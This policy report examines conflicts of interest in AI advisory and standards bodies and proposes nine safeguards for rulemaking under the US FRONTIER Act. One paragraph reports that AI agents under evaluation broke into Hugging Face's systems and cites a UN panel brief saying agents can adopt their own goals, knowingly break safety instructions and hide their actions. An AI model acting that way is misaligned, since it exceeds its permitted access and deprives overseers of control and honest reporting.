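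The drafting committee is Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards organizations. National standards institutes send delegations of experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. A company that can spare an engineer for several years of meetings therefore has an advantage over a charity that can't. European trade union and consumer organizations can take part, but the national institutes cast the votes. The Commission reviews the finished standard, and the presumption applies only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

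In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and calls to delay them grew as it became clear that companies might have to comply without standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the duties to the availability of standards and other guidance. They would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most systems, and by August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

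Dozens of national delegations are slow to reach consensus in any field, so the delay is not evidence that anyone planned it. But when a timetable waits for standards, a company that dislikes the duties gains from every extra month of drafting, and it may employ some of the drafters. A fixed final date limits that gain, and a regulator with its own fallback text ready would limit it further.

### Advice without rulemaking power

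International bodies do not write AI rules, so their experts influence governments only through what they publish. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, chaired the report and had authority over its scope and choice of writers. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarizes a summit session where a speaker described the report's aim as a "ground truth" that deliberately avoids prescribing policy.

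In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a standing body. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for unpaid three-year terms. The panel produces an annual report and can issue briefs on subjects it chooses, but it covers only non-military AI and sets no rules. Euronews (2026) reported that the United States objected to the panel as exceeding the UN's mandate. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over a member nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

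Members of the AI panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval, according to the UN's *FAQ*. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line. This lets them soften the summary, but it also means they have accepted every sentence, whereas no government has to accept anything the AI panel writes.

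The UN AI panel's rules were also less settled at the start than the climate panel's. Governments decide the climate panel's procedures, including its conflict-of-interest policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the resolution creating the AI panel did not specify how its rules would be written, because governments could not agree on detailed principles.

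### The dispute over the UN panel

The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, one of whom had sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, criticized it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They pointed out that the report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and that it included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture.

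Critics also objected that the report relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Developers are often the only source of data on unreleased models, which could explain the panel's reliance on them but is also a reason to mark which claims nobody else has checked. Critics further objected that the report's emphasis on frontier models and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and that the panel did not explain how it had ranked its topics.

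On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief. The brief was about an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

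Four days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Some conflicts are inevitable among 40 experts in one field, so acknowledging them is not damning in itself, and the UN should be judged on how it handles them. According to Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, assessors reviewed declarations before nomination and agreed measures such as recusal where necessary. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the declarations, which the Umeå researchers had asked for in July.

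A tie to a company's donor is also weaker than a tie to the company. The September brief harshly criticised OpenAI's precautions and the way the industry trains its agents, which would be a strange result if the tie had biased the panel in OpenAI's favour. A donor could instead influence the panel by supporting researchers who already think that catastrophic risk deserves the most attention. A brief that stresses loss of control would fit that kind of influence, but it would equally fit an honest reading of an alarming incident.

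Some members of the UN panel have direct ties to the industry. One is Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, who said the same week that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), an AFP report carried by New Vision. The EU's scientific panel could not have appointed her. Open disagreement of this sort makes the UN panel more useful to governments, but its preliminary report presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. Governments could not tell from the report which points the industry members had disputed.

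### Comparing the bodies

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | What members disclose | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice chairs | AI Office | Nobody pays the chairs; the Commission pays contractors | Interests, to the AI Office, which may publish them | AI Office and AI Board must publish an assessment of the code |
| EU scientific panel | Commission | Commission; member states may owe fees for advice | Public declarations of interests | Commission may act on an alert |
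| EU advisory forum | Commission, plus permanent members | The Act provides no pay | The Act requires no declarations | Nobody |
| Standards committee | National standards institutes | Mostly members' employers | The Act requires no declarations | Commission reviews each standard before it has legal effect |
| International AI Safety Report | British government appointed the chair | British government | Government assessed conflicts but has not published the assessment | Nobody |
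| UN panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Members unpaid; three governments and a private fund support the work | Interests, but no published declarations as of July 2026 | Nobody; the panel presents its report to a UN forum |

The committee that writes harmonised standards has the weakest disclosure rules, although its work has the strongest legal effect. A harmonised standard can protect a company from enforcement, but the Act does not require the people who write it to declare anything. The EU's strictest disclosure rules apply to a separate panel, and the Commission can ignore that panel's advice.

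### One scientist, several roles

Yoshua Bengio has served on three of these bodies, as chair of the International AI Safety Report, a member of the EU's scientific panel and co-chair of the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He also chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute and joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research on AI safety. Kahl asks whether anyone checks how these roles interact, and directs the question to the institutions without making an allegation against Bengio.

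In April 2025 the British government announced that it would award £720,000 without competition to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, because Bengio, as the report's chair, needed writers and researchers whom Mila could employ. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that the law required. When asked in the House of Lords to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

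The Alignment Project then gave up to £697,756 over 21 months to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio also founded, for a project he leads. In October 2026 a minister answered that the advisory board has no part in choosing grants and that the money went to the organization, not to Bengio. This deals with the most obvious worry, but the minister did not say what interests board members had declared or whether anyone had recused themselves. It is also unclear whether the board helped set the programme's priorities before the first call for proposals, which came out on the day the government announced the board.

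Institutions have good reason to appoint the same person repeatedly, because few scientists of Bengio's standing work outside the big developers. But this makes the bodies' findings less independent of one another than they look. Mila says its members also contributed to the UN panel's preliminary report. If the British-backed report and the UN panel agree about a risk, a regulator should not count them as two separate confirmations.

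## Safeguards that fit the present design of AI policy

Nine safeguards would make outside advice on AI safer to use. One is publishing members' interests, as critics have asked the UN panel to do. Most of the safeguards could be added to existing bodies or to the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026, according to the House of Representatives. If the bill lapses in January, its sponsors can add safeguards to the next version. Only one safeguard, having the regulator assign auditors, has support from a randomized trial. The table marks those inferred from theory or from a few cases.

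| Safeguard | Needs Congress? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator assigns auditors | Yes | Randomized trial in another industry |
| Disclose all ties, exclude exclusive ones | Only for a register of company payments | Votes of drug advisers; applying it to computing credits is inference |
| Pay experts on the opposing side | Yes, for the money | Theory, plus precedents with no evidence on the quality of rules |
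| Government staff rerun key tests | Yes, for the money | Case studies, theory and part of the audit trial |
| Log contacts before a proposal | No | Logs elsewhere exposed imbalance; any effect on rules is inference |
| Answer formal advice in writing | No | Inference |
| Fixed terms and divided appointments | Yes | Inference, mainly from the vaccine committee |
| Disclose funding and authorship of evidence in comments | No | Inference |
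| Negotiate only narrow technical questions | No | Small studies; the need for a deadline and a fallback is partly inference |

### Auditors assigned by the regulator

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The scheme had several protections like those in the FRONTIER Act. The regulator certified the auditors and could revoke their certification for inaccurate reports. Each audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

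The audits were still unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with those of independent technicians who visited the same plants. Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit. Factories could buy an audit for less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

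The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. These plants had to use randomly assigned auditors, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the work. Technicians made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution, with the dirtiest cutting most. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The regulator was changing its rules in response, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes.

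The FRONTIER Act could use the same method. The Under Secretary would assign each developer an IVO for a fixed period, choosing at random from the licensed firms with no conflict of interest. The IVO would be paid from a developer-financed fund, and yearly auditors would be assigned and paid the same way. This would require an amendment, because the bill has developers retain their own auditors. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as narrow, so a regulation that took away the developers' choice might not survive in court.

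The rechecks would not require amending the House of Representatives bill. It lets the Under Secretary order a licensed IVO to prepare a report that reproduces earlier findings, and it does not require that IVO to be the one that made them. If five developers each received two reports a year and every report had a 20% chance of a recheck, the Under Secretary would order about two rechecks a year, and each developer would have a 36% chance of facing at least one.

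Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, praises the bill for licensing competing IVOs, letting them improve their methods, and allowing the government to revoke a licence when an IVO's work fails. Gujarat's auditors also competed for clients and could lose their certificates, but they competed largely on price and probably on leniency. Fathom is right that an auditor with better methods should get more work. The Under Secretary could arrange this by giving more assignments to IVOs whose findings are confirmed when someone rechecks them.

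The trial is strong evidence about incentives, but it applies only partly to AI. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat a pollution reading, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a safety framework is good enough. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they could not isolate each part's effect, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Random assignment also achieves little if only one or two IVOs have licences.

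The political obstacles are considerable. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to certain complex securities, instead of letting issuers choose the agencies they paid. The final law only ordered a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan. If Congress again leaves the choice with the companies, the rechecks would still be worth having.

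### Which ties to disclose, and whom to exclude

Anyone who formally advises a government on AI rules should publicly declare all ties from the past three years to companies with an interest in those rules. Such ties include shares, research grants and free or discounted computing. The agency should bar people with an exclusive tie from drafting and voting, but let them present evidence. The Under Secretary could write this into the procedures for the FRONTIER Act's expert panels. In Europe, the disclosure rule should apply first to the committee that writes harmonised standards, whose members need not declare anything under the AI Act.

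In Pham-Kanter's study, the FDA advisers who clearly favoured a drug's sponsor were those with ties only to that sponsor. This result applies well to decisions about one company, such as whether its chosen IVO should keep its licence, but less well to general rules. All developers gain from a looser testing rule, so an adviser's ties to three of them don't cancel out. On a general rule, an adviser with such ties should serve as an acknowledged industry representative, balanced by a member with a different interest.

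No study has measured the effect of computing credits. But a professor whose laboratory runs on credits donated by one developer would lose a great deal if the donations stopped, which is reason enough to require disclosure. A form that asks only about income would miss this dependence if the professor receives no personal income from the credits.

An adviser could try to escape exclusion by taking a small fee from a second company, so officials should look at the size of each tie as well as the number. Someone who consults for three developers but owns $400,000 of shares in one of them effectively has an exclusive tie to that company.

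Disclosure also takes up experts' time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reforming the Federal Advisory Committee Landscape for Improved Evidence-based Decision Making*, members of federal committees have to fill in the same financial form before every meeting, even if nothing has changed. The federation suggests an electronic form on which members could confirm that their information is unchanged. It also wants agencies to check members' answers against Open Payments, the federal database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors and hospitals, and to publish their criteria for waiving conflicts of interest.

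AI has no such database. The FRONTIER Act would make each large developer file a yearly statement that names its owners and contacts. Congress could require the statement to also list the company's grants, consulting fees and computing credits to outside experts. Agencies could then catch ties that an adviser did not disclose.

### Paying for the other side

For each major AI rule, the agency should pay for technical experts chosen by groups that represent the people the rule protects. The agency should show these experts the evidence it received from developers and let them respond before it publishes the proposed rule. Congress would have to provide the money, since the FRONTIER Act authorizes none for this.

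The case for paying opposing experts rests mainly on the models in which paid advocates and rebuttal bring out more evidence. A token opponent is less useful. According to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Mila fellowship programme, the EU's expert group on AI ethics had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

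Several regulators have paid for public participation, with mixed success. The Canada Energy Regulator funds individuals and non-profit groups to prepare evidence and take part in hearings. In the United States, a 1975 law let the Federal Trade Commission pay people who could not otherwise afford to take part in its consumer-protection rulemakings. Businesses complained that the money went to groups that agreed with the commission's staff, and Congress cut the programme back in 1980 and later abolished it.

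California's utilities regulator has had a similar scheme since the 1980s. After a decision, the utilities pay a group's costs if it made a substantial contribution. In 2013 the state auditor found that the regulator generally followed the law in making awards but was often slow. The scheme's survival suggests that a regulated industry can tolerate paying its critics, but it does not show that decisions improved.

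The California model's payment terms would suit an AI rule badly. A group with two employees cannot wait a year or more for its money, and a group paid only if the regulator likes its arguments has a reason to make arguments the regulator will like. A fixed fee, paid in advance by a body other than the agency writing the rule, would avoid both problems. The National Science Foundation, for example, could award it through an open competition. Two engineers for six months would cost perhaps $500,000 with overheads, not much more than the $432,000 that big businesses spent on average on research and information for one EPA negotiation.

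Developers could fairly object to public funding for their opponents, but one justification is that it buys the agency evidence it would otherwise lack. The agency should ask for a specific product, such as a written check of the developers' five most important claims, and publish the result even if the experts conclude that the developers were right.

### Staff who can rerun a test

If a binding requirement depends on a company's test result, government staff should repeat the test first, or the agency should state in the rule that nobody has repeated it. The Commerce Department's testing centre should do this work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Obernolte to write the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists'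 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening June's executive order and argues that trust in institutions is not enough reason to accept AI's high-stakes outputs without verifiable evidence.

The case for this safeguard is stronger than for most of the others. NIST could not judge the NSA's elliptic curves, and the FAA could not judge Boeing's flight software. The theory of advice also supports it. The Gujarat trial included rechecks too, but could not separate their effect from that of its other measures.

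Matching the British institute's budget would cost about $70 million a year more than the centre gets now. The government spent about $373 million on 960 advisory committees in 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the increase would be a little under a fifth of that amount.

Hiring will be difficult at government salaries, and the people hired may soon leave for the companies whose models they test. Von Knebel describes mixed evidence on whether such moves corrupt regulators. Some studies found that companies preferred to hire the tougher regulators, but commissioners who later joined an industry became friendlier to it in their last year in office. A sensible compromise is to let testers move to industry but take them off a company's models as soon as they start discussing a job with it. A complete ban would probably deter too many good applicants to be worthwhile.

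The centre should publish its test methods, but the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary a reason not to publish any. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods. Congress could fix this by requiring both the methods and the assessment.

Rerunning tests won't reveal a result that a company withheld, as Boeing did with its simulator test, and employees may be the only people who can report it. According to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report serious safety incidents confidentially, and Congress could extend that channel to cover withheld tests.

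### A log of early contacts

From the day work on a rule starts, the agency should publish the date, participants and subject of every outside contact about it, normally within a week. It should also publish any documents it receives, with trade secrets removed. An agency can adopt this practice without Congress. The EU's AI Office could do the same for its meetings with the companies that signed the code of practice.

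The best American model is the Federal Communications Commission's disclosure rule. In most of its rulemakings, anyone who lobbies the staff in person must file a public summary of the conversation, usually within two business days. This leaves the staff less to write. The commission tightened the rule in 2011 after complaints that summaries were missing or too vague.

The EPA's logs showed how heavily industry dominated the early contacts, but Wagner and colleagues counted those contacts long after it was too late for a missing group to ask for a meeting. A log would be more useful if outsiders could read it while staff were still drafting. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have compared rules written with and without a live log.

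Keeping the log would take little time. If a rule had 178 contacts before its proposal, the average for those EPA rules, and each entry took 15 minutes, the work would take about 45 hours.

A log could push conversations to places that don't keep one. This is a serious problem in AI policy, because companies can talk to the White House's Super Intelligence Force instead of the agency. The agency can at least log what the White House passes on to it. Only the President or Congress could require the White House to keep a log, so the agency's log would be incomplete but still better than the present record.

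### Written answers to advice

When a formal advisory body makes a recommendation, the official who receives it should publish within 60 days what the government will do about it and why. This should apply to the FRONTIER Act's expert panels and to alerts from the EU's scientific panel, since officials don't have to reply publicly to either.

The FRONTIER Act already imposes a similar duty on companies. A developer has 14 days to tell its IVO what it will do about each recommended correction, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. An Under Secretary who rejects an expert panel's advice on a licence would have no such duty to respond.

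Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table with each final decision, listing the comments they received and why they accepted or dismissed them. Von Knebel thinks this strengthens legitimacy, which is plausible, but the brief contains no measurements of the effect.

Officials may respond with boilerplate. Advisory bodies can make evasion harder by issuing only a few, numbered recommendations. Even a poor answer would commit the official to a reason that Congress, a court or a later official could examine. But answering might not change the decision, as when the FDA approved aducanumab despite its committee's vote.

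### Terms and appointments

Members of a standing AI panel should serve fixed, staggered terms, and no single official should control all the seats. Congress should write these rules and the expertise required of members into the statute, because an official who writes a charter can also rewrite it. The licensing panels under the FRONTIER Act are the obvious place to start.

One workable design has nine members serving six-year terms, with three seats opening every two years. The National Academies of Sciences would nominate two or three qualified people for each seat, and the Under Secretary would choose one. A president could fill six of the nine seats in a four-year term but could not replace all the members in a day, the way Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee.

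The evidence comes mostly from that one episode, and the details are inference. The administration would probably object that it is entitled to choose its own advisers, but this design would still let it do so, as long as it chose qualified people and waited for vacancies. It could also keep as many private advisers as it liked.

Fixed terms won't help if nobody calls a meeting. During Trump's first term, federal science committees met less often than their charters required, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The statute should therefore let a majority of members convene the panel. The main drawback of fixed terms is that a bad appointment would also last six years, so the official would need power to remove a member for misconduct or an undisclosed conflict.

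### Evidence in comments

A commenter who relies on a study should state who paid for it, whether the commenter wrote it, and whether others can see the data. The Under Secretary could ask for these disclosures in the notice that accompanies a proposed rule. The request would apply to both companies and advocacy groups, since Tran and colleagues found that both cite their own work in AI dockets.

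There is no evidence yet that such disclosure improves rules. It would probably help staff decide which claims to check first, especially when the agency cannot obtain the data. Disclosure would take a few minutes per study.

A study's merit doesn't depend on who paid for it, and the agency must consider a relevant comment even if its author leaves the disclosure questions blank. But staff cannot check everything, so it is reasonable for them to look first where an error would most help the sponsor. The agency should publish the answers and note which questions were left blank.

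### Narrow negotiations

An agency should negotiate an AI rule only when the question is technical and limited, when it can identify all the affected groups, and when it has already published a draft that it will adopt if talks fail by a fixed date. The format and procedure of developers' reports under the FRONTIER Act are a good candidate. The act allows regulations on them but does not require any, and it sets no deadline. Developers, auditors, state attorneys general and safety researchers all have to produce or read those reports, so each has something to contribute.

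The evidence on negotiated rulemaking is thin, and the best reason to try it for AI rules is that participants learn from each other. Developers could still stall and let the agency proceed with its own draft. That would be acceptable if the draft were sound, so the agency should write it before the talks start. The negotiation should not cover what counts as an acceptable catastrophic risk, because the people most at risk have no obvious representative.

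### A 180-day rule, date by date

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The requirements must cover how a developer sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and responds to incidents. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the final rule would be due on 30 June. If a later bill with the same deadline became law instead, every date in the table would move back by the length of the delay.

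| Date | Step | Safeguard | If time runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Drafting starts | Contact log opens; advisers declare their ties | Keep both |
| 1 February | Opposing experts start work | They see the developers' evidence and answer it | Keep |
| 1–26 February | Staff check the main technical claims | Testing centre reruns three tests | Rerun one |
| 1 March | Draft goes to the White House for review | Log records what the White House passes on | Keep |
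| 22 March | Agency publishes the proposal | Log and test results go into the docket | Keep |
| 26 April | First comments close | Commenters disclose funding and authorship | Keep |
| 6 May | Replies to other people's comments close | Opposing experts answer new claims | Drop |
| 7 June | Final text goes to the White House | Staff finish written answers to advice | Answer the main points only |
| 30 June | Agency issues the final rule | Written answers come out with it | Publish the rest later |

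An invented example shows how the steps connect. In January a developer tells staff that its new model scored 40% on a test of help with biological weapons, below the 50% threshold for extra precautions in its framework. The meeting appears in the log within a week. In February an expert working for the safety groups points out that the developer ran the test without web search. The testing centre repeats the test with web search, and the model scores 58%. The March proposal therefore requires developers to test models with the tools that users will have. Commenters can argue about the cost of that requirement, but they can no longer treat 40% as the model's real score.

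Three safeguards are not in the timetable. Assigned auditors belong in the separate rule on licensing IVOs. A standing panel with divided appointments would take too long to set up, because selecting members for the old vaccine committee took about two years. Without a panel, staff would have to consult experts individually. The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover such consultations, so the log and the declarations of ties matter more. Negotiation would also take too long, since even the Education Department, which negotiates routinely, averaged 415 days per rule.

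If the office falls behind, it should cut the written answers first, then the reply period, then all but one of the reruns. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the framework rule at least once a year, so staff could do the postponed work before the first review, in mid-2028. The office should cut the opposing experts last, because evidence that arrives after the proposal may be too late to use.

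The White House review is the weakest part of the plan. The timetable allows about three weeks for each of two reviews, but the executive order that governs them normally allows up to 90 days each, so the two could take all 180 days. The White House would have to agree in advance to faster reviews.

The Under Secretary could avoid the problem by claiming good cause and issuing an interim final rule without first proposing it, because the bill requires the usual rulemaking procedure, which includes that exception. But courts have generally been reluctant to accept a deadline alone as good cause, and skipping the proposal would remove the public's only formal chance to comment before the rule took effect.

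A rule issued in August, a few weeks after the deadline, with evidence from both sides would probably be better than one issued in June with evidence only from developers. Delay does have a drawback, because the Act would block new state requirements from the first day. But large developers would not have to publish their frameworks until 1 January 2028, and the Act's own list of what a framework must contain would apply even if the detailed rule were late.

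Congress could also give the new office a year instead of 180 days to write the IVO licensing rule, so that it would not have to write its three most important rules at the same time. This would delay the first IVO reports by up to six months, which is a real loss, but it would give the office more time to get the rules on auditors' conflicts of interest right.

### Are there enough independent experts?

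Developers employ or fund many of the people who understand frontier models, so strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave a panel with few such experts. The FDA had this problem when it reviewed a diabetes drug's heart risks without a cardiologist. In a hypothetical pool of 100 qualified advisers, 70 have some tie to industry, and 20 of those are tied to only one company. Banning everyone with a tie leaves 30 candidates, while banning only people tied to a single company leaves 80. The second rule always leaves at least as many candidates as the first, and often far more.

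The EU's scientific panel tests this objection because it excludes anyone who is not independent of AI providers. If the Commission can keep the panel filled with people who understand the newest models, the shortage is less severe than developers suggest. Otherwise, the exclusive-tie rule will look like the better choice.

On some subjects, such as how a company trained its latest model, the only experts may be the company's employees. An agency should question them and record the meeting in the log, but give them no vote.

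### Does procedure make rules too slow?

AI models change in months, while the EPA has taken about three years on average to write a substantial rule. Extra steps could add to the delay, and an industry that dislikes a rule can use each step to stall. But most of these safeguards run alongside work the agency has to do anyway. In the 180-day timetable, only the ten-day reply period and a few days for written answers add time, about two weeks in total. Slow White House reviews could add far more.

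This objection is strongest in emergencies. If a model appears likely to help with an attack, nobody should wait for a panel to meet. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary provisionally suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and none of the nine safeguards should delay that suspension. The log, the test results and the advisers' ties should be published before the Secretary replaces the suspension with a final order, with any details that would help an attacker redacted.
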